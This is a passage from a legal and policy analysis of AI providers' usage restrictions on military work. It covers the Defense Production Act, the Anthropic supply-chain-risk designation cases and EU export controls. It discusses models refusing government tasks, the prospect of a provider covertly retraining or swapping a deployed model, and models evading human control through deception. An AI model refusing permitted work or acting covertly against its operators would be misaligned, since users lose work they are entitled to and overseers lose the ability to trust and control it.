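An "any lawful use" clause most directly affects the usage policy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's policy for military work was already looser than its policy for ordinary customers. In January 2026 the military policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

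The court found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and because it had no direct view of how the department used Claude, it might never have known if officials had broken the agreement. A contractual ban still gives government lawyers a reason to stop a project, but the clause would remove that reason whenever the use is lawful.

Refusals come from a model's training, so if Larkfield's model declines to choose targets, it will still decline after Larkfield signs a new contract. A clause that permits the customer to try any lawful use does not require the model to comply. But if Larkfield promises that the model will perform any lawful task, each refusal of such a task could be a breach, and Larkfield might then have to retrain the model or lose the contract.

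In 2025, the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which shows why agencies worry about refusals. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. Government users need different refusal settings from the public, but a provider can supply them while keeping a few contractual bans.

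Monitoring depends on where the model runs and who can read the records. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot block anything. An "any lawful use" clause need not prohibit monitoring, but it makes monitoring less useful to the provider. Larkfield could no longer look for uses that its policy bans and would have to judge from a prompt whether an operation was lawful, usually without knowing its location, the orders given or the legal advice behind it.

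### Who should set the limits

The government's case rests on democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither has such control over a private company's usage policy. At a meeting with Anthropic on 24 February, Hegseth said that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. The government's case also has a practical basis, since an officer cannot wait during an operation for a vendor to interpret a vague term in its policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted much of this argument and wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

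Anthropic argued that it knew where Claude was likely to fail. In emails to the department, Amodei wrote that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that its limits came from the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This is a claim about how well the product works, which an elected official's authority cannot change. Makers of other equipment also set operating limits, and a sensible buyer would want to know them.

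The department could answer that it can test the model itself on classified problems that Anthropic never sees. It may therefore learn more than Anthropic about some military uses. But Hegseth's preference for speed makes it less certain that the department would run such tests before deployment. A contract could address this by making a restriction expire when the model passes an agreed test, which would give the department a way to remove the restriction and the provider a reason to accept its removal.

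The dispute over surveillance is harder to settle by testing. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability problem. But it also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a perfectly reliable model would make that concern worse. The government has the stronger claim to decide such questions, provided that Congress decides them. Until it does, an "any lawful use" clause lets the executive use a model in ways that old statutes fail to prohibit, while a vendor's ban lets one company set the limits.

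Competition limits what any vendor can achieve by refusing work. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) noted that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work too. If Larkfield refuses a dangerous task on safety grounds, the department may use a less careful rival, so the refusal would keep Larkfield's model out of the task but might not stop the task from being done.

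### The powers in the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Only three of its seven original titles remain, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, so the Act no longer gives the government a general power to seize a company's model weights. Officials instead have to order the company to supply what they need.

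Title I contains the Act's main powers to compel suppliers. Under a priority order, a supplier must serve the government before its other customers. If the Department of War placed such an order for most of Larkfield's computing capacity, the shipping company in Singapore might have to wait for its answers. The Act would protect Larkfield from damages for delays caused by obeying the order. Officials use priority orders regularly, including for software, and Rozenshtein considers this power well established.

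The president can also require a company to accept a contract it is capable of performing, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he deems necessary or appropriate for national defense. During the Korean War, officials used the allocation power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. The government has barely used it since, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

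Title VII lets officials require reports, examine records and issue subpoenas to learn whether industry can meet defense needs. These powers can place a direct reporting duty on a provider that sells nothing to the government.

Most of these powers are temporary. They lapsed for a time in late 2025 before Congress extended them to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. It was part of a short-term funding package that became law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). According to the list in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, Title I's compulsion powers and Title VII's information-gathering power expire, but a few provisions, including the protection from damages, do not. The Congressional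 Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a pending bill that would extend the Act for five years and amend it.

### The reporting requirement of 2023

President Biden used Title VII in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, to require companies to report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing or intended to develop. The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, that had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did.

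The order gave examples of such risks: a model could make it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it could find and exploit software flaws automatically, or it could evade human control through deception. Safeguards did not take a model outside the definition, so Larkfield could not have avoided reporting by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

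Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected them, and how the model performed in red-team testing. Until officials set more precise criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in ECCN 4E091. Unlike that listing, the order covered models that never left the company's servers, but it did not restrict their transfer.

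In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports from companies that had passed the threshold or expected to within six months. It never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The order came closer to an AI safety law than anything in the export rules, but it mainly required disclosure, so a developer that did little testing would have had few results to report.

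The order also sets a precedent for later governments. Rozenshtein points out that this makes it harder for a provider to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But the power to ask a company what it is building does not imply that the government can also direct the work.

### The threat to Anthropic

In autumn 2025, the Department of War and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to the department's staff. The department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

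At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the threat the same day. On 26 February, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

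The government apparently dropped the idea of compulsion on 27 February, according to Lawfare, and excluded Anthropic instead. Courts have since disagreed about the exclusion. The government never issued an order under the Act, so no court has decided whether one would have been valid.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) describe the threat as an attempt to force a company to redesign its product's safety architecture. The later court record supports a narrower description, because the disputed restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically. The department could have received the same weights under a different contract, which would have been a much smaller demand than an order to change Claude's training.

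### Whether the Act can remove a contract term

The government's best argument is that a contractual restriction is separate from the product. Claude has the same weights with or without the two bans, so an order to supply it for all lawful uses would change only the conditions of sale. The allocation power covers services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary. The court record offers some support for this view, since Anthropic had already given the department a looser policy than it gave commercial customers, and terms that can vary from buyer to buyer look less like part of the model.

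Anthropic could reply that it sold a restricted service and had never offered an unrestricted one. Under Commerce Department regulations, a company may reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or perform the service, or if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Those rules help Anthropic, but they apply only if Commerce does not direct otherwise, so the government could try to override them.

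Hegseth had also told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. That makes it harder to claim that national defense required this particular model, though courts would probably give a president considerable room to judge what defense requires. Rozenshtein quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's view that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", but thinks the broad language on allocation arguably favors the government.

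That assessment seems right for a restriction that exists only in the contract, but the argument weakens as the restriction becomes more technical. If Larkfield ran a filter on its servers, officials could call switching it off a change of settings. But if Larkfield had never sold the model without the filter, and would have to test and support it in that form, its claim that the unfiltered version was a new product would be stronger than Anthropic's.

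### Whether the Act can compel retraining

An order to retrain a model would require Larkfield to make something that does not yet exist. Larkfield would have to choose new training data, run the training and check that removing one refusal had not damaged other behaviour. The government's best argument is that the Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. Some agencies have also taken the view that they can make companies accept contracts for products those companies do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have clearly stated such a power if it had intended to grant it.

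Under the major questions doctrine, courts have become more sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes. The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones are a partial precedent. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows some compulsion, than it did under the older, vaguer law in the Apple cases.

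Compelled retraining would also bring back the argument that a developer's training choices are editorial decisions. If they are, an order to reverse them could compel the company to express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The argument is stronger for a model's answers to political questions than for its refusal to guide a drone.

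An order to drop a usage restriction therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving in court, while an order to retrain probably does not, unless Congress amends the Act. Wilful disobedience is a crime, so a provider might still give in before any ruling. Larkfield's safest course would be to comply under protest and ask a judge within days to block the order temporarily. If Larkfield had already installed the weights on a closed military network, the department could be using the model without the restriction before the judge had considered the request.

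## Designation as a supply-chain risk

A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that lets a US agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' work on those systems. The Department of War designated Anthropic under two statutes in March 2026, after the company refused to lift two restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, winning in California and losing in Washington.

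### The two definitions

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that suppliers could introduce counterfeit or malicious code into military networks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The statute defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, add a harmful function to it or "otherwise subvert" it, to spy on it or to disrupt or degrade its operation. National security systems include those that handle intelligence, are used to command forces or form part of a weapon.

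The U.S. Congress enacted the newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, in the *SECURE Technology Act* (2018). The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the statute's definition of supply-chain risk. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage information technology, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the technology's operation or the information on it. The term "any person" plainly includes an American software company, which would be much harder to classify as an adversary.

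| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Catch-all verb | Subvert | Manipulate |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that an agency buys |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance, but the Constitution may | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
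| Court review | Ordinary suit in a federal district court | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and no other court |

Each statute also requires several officials to take part. Under section 3252, the Secretary of War must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Under section 4713, the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, an agency head needs a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer finding a significant risk.

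If the department feared that Larkfield would tamper with an update, it could test each new version before installing it, or let the contract end and buy from someone else. To designate Larkfield, the secretary would have to determine that no such measure was reasonably available.

### How far an exclusion reaches

A designation under section 3252 excludes the supplier from working on national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. It also covers technology that a contractor must use for that work, but not equipment that the contractor acquires incidentally. A shipbuilder could not build Claude into a targeting system for the Navy, but it could keep using Claude to answer staff questions about holidays. The secretary cannot use the section to exclude a company from other agencies. Just Security describes the section as a tailored power to protect the military's most sensitive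 systems.

Section 4713 covers more of an agency's purchases because it is not limited to national security systems. The head of any executive agency can use it to bar contracts with the supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier to perform work for that agency. Neither statute lets an official order a defense contractor to end unrelated business with the supplier.

### The Anthropic case

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop the company's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The next afternoon, before Hegseth's deadline had passed, President Trump directed every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain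 risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this last order.

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic, set out the department's justification in a four-page memorandum written the following Monday, 2 March. He objected that Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those in law, wanted a role in approving operations, had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. He also warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a mission.

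Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic learned of them the next day. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close". The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, dates this order to 5 March, while *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives 6 March.

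Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the presidential directive, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military AI purchases during a war. MeriTalk reported that, with the section 4713 designation still in effect, contractors could not use Claude on defense contracts.

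The department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. Anthropic filed a second petition in case the court treated this as a new decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The D.C. Circuit joined it to the first.

Lin gave final judgment on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process, and violated section 3252 and the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids arbitrary agency decisions. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled in favor of agencies that had taken no final action against the company. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

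On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion. (The Clearinghouse's summary gets this backwards and has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition.)

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. A week later, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Samuel Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He relies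 on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive. Those cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but not how often it declines to.

### Whether "manipulate" requires bad intent

Nobody has shown that Anthropic tried to sabotage a military system, so the designation under section 4713 is lawful only if a supplier can "manipulate" a product without intending harm. The majority thought a supplier could, and held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the statute, citing the effects of Anthropic's restrictions rather than any hostile plan.

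The wording gives the majority a reasonable argument. "Maliciously" describes only one item in the list, the introduction of unwanted functions. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, although it could have copied an existing statute about adversaries. In ordinary English, "manipulate" need not imply wrongdoing, as when a pilot manipulates the controls of an aircraft. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, reports that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling.

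The rest of the list supports a narrower reading of "manipulate." The word follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, and courts often read a general word at the end of a list as similar in kind to the specific ones before it. The word "otherwise" strengthens this reading because it presents the earlier items as examples of manipulation. Frazier adds that the records of Congress's debates describe a different kind of threat from the one the majority found.

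Under the broad reading, almost any supplier could also meet the definition, because every software company shapes a product's design to control how it functions, and that alone would count as manipulation. Anthropic objects in its petition that the rule gives the secretary power over all contractors without evidence of "hostility or bad motive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The majority could answer that the secretary must still find exclusion necessary, but that requirement is a weak limit if courts defer heavily to the finding.

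Henderson had called the decision a spectacular overreach at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Because she concluded that the exclusion lacked statutory authority, she did not need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

Lin interpreted only section 3252. Michael had written that Anthropic sought "an operational veto" through its contract, which he said met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin replied that the statute concerns covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She noted that the department's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". She refused to treat a company as a potential adversary for asking difficult questions or bargaining stubbornly.

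Part of her reasoning also applies to section 4713, since both laws mention sabotage and malicious functions, but her argument about adversaries does not. The narrower reading of "manipulate" therefore depends on interpreting the list as a whole, and a court that interprets each word separately can reasonably reach the opposite result.

### Whether training a model is control over it

The government first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a mission. Anthropic answered with evidence that its models do not change after delivery and that it cannot access, alter or shut them down on the department's systems. It also cannot update them like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace the old one. The government offered nothing to rebut this and told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

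The government then shifted its argument to the next version, saying that Anthropic might secretly train a new model to follow the company's moral and policy judgments and that the department might not notice before relying on it. Government lawyers said that models were too large and opaque to evaluate, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*.

Lin found no evidence that the department's tests would miss such a change. The department and its cloud suppliers test every new Claude model before they approve it, using prompts like those they expect in real work. The department also decides when to install a new version. Many other technology suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Only the department's distrust of Anthropic remained, and Lin did not consider that enough.

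The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to what Anthropic does before delivery. The company trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and blocks it from some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. The majority observed that these restrictions had interrupted government users' work more than once. At the hearing, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

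Section 4713 supports the majority on one point, because it covers manipulation of a product's "design" as well as its operation. A supplier that hides a fault in the design doesn't need later access to the product. But the two disputed limits were only in the contract, and the refusals the majority mentioned came from other restrictions. The government therefore needed to predict that Anthropic would train the disputed limits into a future model without saying so.

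That prediction has some basis, since the company described the limits as essential to its purpose, and tests cannot cover every situation in which a model might be used in a war. However, Anthropic had announced its position and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which a company planning to deceive its customer would be unlikely to do.

The majority also relied on a dispute over an actual operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in it, and the majority thought this left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Michael added that Anthropic had once suggested the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. This is the government's most practical argument, because a commander cannot plan an operation that depends on such a call. Lin answered that nobody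 at Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and that Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it less obviously justifies barring every contractor from using Claude on the department's work, including work unrelated to weapons.

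### Urgency, notice and less intrusive measures

Section 4713 normally lets a supplier respond before being excluded, but Hegseth acted before giving notice. The D.C. Circuit majority found this constitutional because the department promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then gave it a fair opportunity to contest them. The decision of 3 June ended that process.

Anthropic objects that nothing was urgent enough to justify delaying its chance to respond. The department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months while barring contractors from using it, and Michael was still exchanging drafts with Amodei. The government can reply that replacing a model takes time, whereas each new project that depends on Claude makes the problem worse. That would explain why the department banned new uses immediately but planned to remove old ones slowly, though not why it could not have given Anthropic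 a few days to answer a four-page memorandum.

Lin thought an earlier hearing would have been especially valuable because Anthropic could have corrected the department's mistake about access to deployed models. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's decision of 18 August in *Hesai*, about a firm that the department had labelled a Chinese military company. That court required advance notice unless the government showed a particular need for speed. Lin saw no such need, since the department could decline to install a new model while it heard Anthropic's objections.

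Lin also found that the department had not followed the procedure for section 3252. Michael, rather than the under secretary for intelligence, had written the risk assessment, and the letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measures. Hegseth had said that none were available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered them. The obvious alternative was to end Anthropic's contracts in the ordinary way. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* also contrasts the designation with winding down the relationship.

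The government argued that ordinary procurement powers would not keep Anthropic out of subcontracts. This is a serious point because a contractor can build Claude into a product that the department buys under another name. But Michael's memorandum did not include this argument, and Lin noted that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers that the government has suspended or debarred.

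### Whether the government punished speech

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for protected speech, even if it could lawfully have ended the contract for another reason. Both courts agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the government's actions were serious enough to count as punishment. They disagreed about whether the speech caused those actions.

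The D.C. Circuit majority concluded from the order of events that the "nub of this dispute was contractual", in a part of the opinion reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had promoted limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a large award in July 2025. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The department acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. The majority disapproved of Hegseth's language about "virtue-signaling" but read his post as mainly an objection to the refusal.

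Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. The contractual limits had existed for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a risk, and the threat of designation came only after the dispute became public. Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought the government had undermined its own explanation by arguing that Anthropic might alter a model regardless of the contract. If that were true, accepting the terms would not have removed the supposed risk.

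The timing doesn't show whether the government acted because of Amodei's refusal of the terms or his criticism of them, since he did both in the same public statement. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, but it gives both kinds of reason. It first lists the contract terms and the approval role, then says that Anthropic's publicity and hostility increased the risk. A court that asks whether the refusal was a real reason can find for the government. Lin, however, required the government to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, which is much harder to show from the memorandum.

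She also pointed to government conduct that was inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, and the White House later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. The government could answer that a product can be both valuable and risky, and that dependence on a supplier makes the supplier's power more worrying. That would explain the threat to compel supply better than it explains why Michael was optimistic about a new contract the day after the designation.

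### How both judgments can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review actions under section 4713, so Lin could not set that designation aside. The D.C. Circuit did not review the section 3252 designation or the directives of 27 February. Michael was therefore right about section 4713 when he said on 3 September that Anthropic remained designated (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026).

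In practice, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it. Under Lin's judgment, civilian agencies cannot carry out the president's ban, and defense contractors can use Claude in their other business. An agency may still choose another supplier for ordinary reasons. The narrower restrictions matter commercially because Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

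The scope of the measures also explains part of the disagreement over speech. Anthropic's refusal to accept a military contract term could explain its exclusion from military work, but it hardly explains a ban at the housing finance agency or an order to every defense contractor to stop buying from the company. Scope does not explain the whole disagreement, however, because Lin also found the narrower section 3252 designation retaliatory, and the two courts disagree about why the department acted as it did in early March.

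Neither court has to follow the other. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, had paused an appeal over Lin's preliminary order until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about the motive, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the dispute. The full D.C. Circuit could first remove much of the conflict by rehearing the case and adopting Henderson's view of the statute.

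Until then, other agencies could try to use section 4713 themselves. Each would have to make its own findings and defend them in the D.C. Circuit, where the majority's broad reading now applies. Anthropic could still cite Lin's judgment to argue that a new exclusion was the old presidential ban in another form.

### Three other vendors under the majority's rule

Marlow, a hypothetical company, sells mapping software to the department. Its contract openly forbids using the software to choose targets for drones, but the software works the same way for every task. Marlow can sue for breach, but a lawsuit would not change how the software works. If Marlow never supplies updates, the majority's reasoning offers little basis for a designation, since Marlow has built no restriction into the software and has no later chance to add one.

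Marlow's case is weaker if it sends security patches. An official could predict that the company would write its contractual limit into the next patch, a prediction close to the one the government made about Claude. Marlow's openness about the limit would then give it little protection, even though the department would know exactly what to plan for. As Lin reads section 3252, an open refusal is not subversion.

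Suppose Larkfield, by contrast, accepts every lawful use, but its model sometimes refuses a harmless request about explosives because of its safety training. The refusal is unpredictable, although Larkfield chose to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The majority's concern about restrictions that block government tasks applies directly, as does Katsas's remark about unpredictability.

Almost every provider trains its models to refuse some requests, so this reading could let the department designate nearly any provider. The main limit would have to be the requirement to consider less intrusive measures. Larkfield could supply a version with different refusal settings, as Anthropic did for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the department could test it on the requests that failed. A refusal caused by a training error would also be hard to call manipulation, even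 under a broad definition, because nobody intended to control that part of the model's behaviour.

Castell, another hypothetical company, runs a planning model on the department's cloud and replaces it overnight without telling anyone. It agrees to every contract term and wants only to improve the product. Castell fits the majority's rule best because it can change how a military system works after the department has tested and approved it.

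Castell also shows a weakness in the narrower reading. Its updates are covert, but it is not an adversary and does not intend sabotage, so section 3252 would probably not apply. If "manipulate" in section 4713 also requires bad intent, the department would have to rely on its ordinary contract powers against Castell, the vendor with the most control over the department's systems. Those powers may be enough, since the department could require approval before each update and block Castell's access until the company agreed.

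## Classification in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Larkfield's customers and rivals abroad must follow their own countries' export lists. Much of the wording in the European and British lists matches the American one because governments negotiate it together in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 countries. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items and then write them into national law, but the group itself issues no licences. China is not a member and draws up its own lists.

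### How Wassenaar worded a software control

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added a control aimed at companies that sold hacking tools to repressive governments. Entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 covered systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, which defeats a computer's protections. Entry 4.E.1.c covered technology for developing intrusion software. The members did not list intrusion software itself because, according to a presentation by the Arrangement, each piece is different and listing it could have made any infected computer an export violation.

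Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they had meant to curb trade in surveillance systems, not the attack code that security researchers study. But researchers who find a flaw often write code to show that it can be exploited, and under the agreed wording, explaining that code to a software maker abroad could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, vendors such as Symantec and FireEye also complained that the definition covered legitimate security products, because they hook into a system and modify its code.

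BIS proposed adopting the entries in May 2015 and received what Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) calls a deluge of comments, many warning that the rule would discourage research. The United States then paused adoption, although every other member had already put the control into law, according to a participant in the later talks writing in The Hill. Wassenaar members narrowed the control in December 2017. The technology entries no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). The first term covers analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it.

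The members did not find a technical description that separates a defender's code from an attacker's, probably because the code can be identical, so they exempted two activities instead. Such an exemption works for a researcher's email, which has a known recipient and purpose. It would work less well for model weights, since a customer who receives them to repair software can also use them to attack it. An entry for "models that find software flaws" would therefore repeat the mistake of 2013, and an exemption for defensive work would only partly correct it.

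### The EU Dual-Use Regulation

Regulation 2021/821 applies directly in every EU member state, but national authorities issue the licences. Its main list, Annex I, combines the Wassenaar dual-use list with the lists of the groups that deal with nuclear, missile, chemical and biological technology. The annex has ten categories, which run from nuclear materials to aerospace.

The Regulation treats software and technology as items, much as the EAR do, and its definitions leave the same doubt about whether model weights count as software or technology. It is clearer about transmission. Under the definitions reproduced by EU Monitor, an exporter includes anyone who decides to make listed software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. If a Larkfield subsidiary in Dublin put a listed file on a server for a Brazilian customer, it would probably need a licence before the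 customer downloaded anything. The European Union (2021) acknowledged in recital 11 of the Regulation that this could burden companies that use cloud storage, and called for general licences or common interpretations to help them.

Ordinary remote access probably falls outside this definition because a customer who only sends prompts does not receive the software, but the Regulation does not address the point. The Regulation also has no deemed-export rule, so an Indian engineer could open the weights in the Dublin office without causing an export. Opening them on a trip to India would be an export.

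No entry in Annex I covers a model because of its size or general ability. The nearest entries are the EU versions of the intrusion-software controls. The software entry covers only products "specially designed or modified" for its purpose, so it does not cover Larkfield's main model, though it could cover a version fine-tuned to write and deliver attack code. The technology entry is harder to exclude. A note to the list limits most technology controls to information specific to the listed item. British guidance on an equivalent note gives the example of an electronic converter that works from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius. If the technique used to produce it also makes ordinary converters, the technique is not controlled. A model's general programming ability looks like such a shared technique. But Larkfield could not rely on the note completely, because the note concerns technology for listed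 items and intrusion software is not itself listed.

An unlisted model can still need a licence under Article 4, the Regulation's catch-all. The article applies if the authorities tell an exporter that an item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it and wait for a decision. "Military end use" mainly means building the item into listed military equipment, or using it to develop, produce or maintain such equipment. A model that guides a drone for an embargoed army would qualify, but one that schedules the army's lorries might not. Sales to a NATO ally's ministry fall outside the military end-use provision because the ally is not under an embargo.

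Article 5 adds a separate catch-all for cyber-surveillance items, meaning those specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data or communications. The authorities can require a licence if such an item may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The definition includes tools that analyse data as well as tools that collect it, so a model tuned to pick out dissidents from intercepted messages could fall under it even if another company did the intercepting. An untuned model probably would not, even if it were useful for repression, which makes the "specially designed" requirement the largest gap in the rule for general-purpose models.

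The Regulation also controls technical assistance, which the law firm Hughes Hubbard describes as covering advice, training and the transmission of working knowledge, including by telephone. The licence requirement mostly concerns help with listed items for the uses in Article 4, so it rarely affects engineers who support an unlisted model. A member state can add items to a national list for reasons of public security, so it could control model weights without waiting for EU or Wassenaar controls.

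### The military exclusion in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI products sold or used inside the Union, so it can apply even when nothing crosses a border. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

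Legislators explained the exclusion in recital 24. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, they relied on the clause of the EU treaties that leaves national security to the member states, and considered public international law a more appropriate framework for military AI. The recital also deals with mixed uses, in three ways:

- A provider that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must make it comply with the Act.
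- An army may take a civilian system and use it for military purposes, and that use is outside the Act.
- If someone uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies, and the user must ensure that the system complies.

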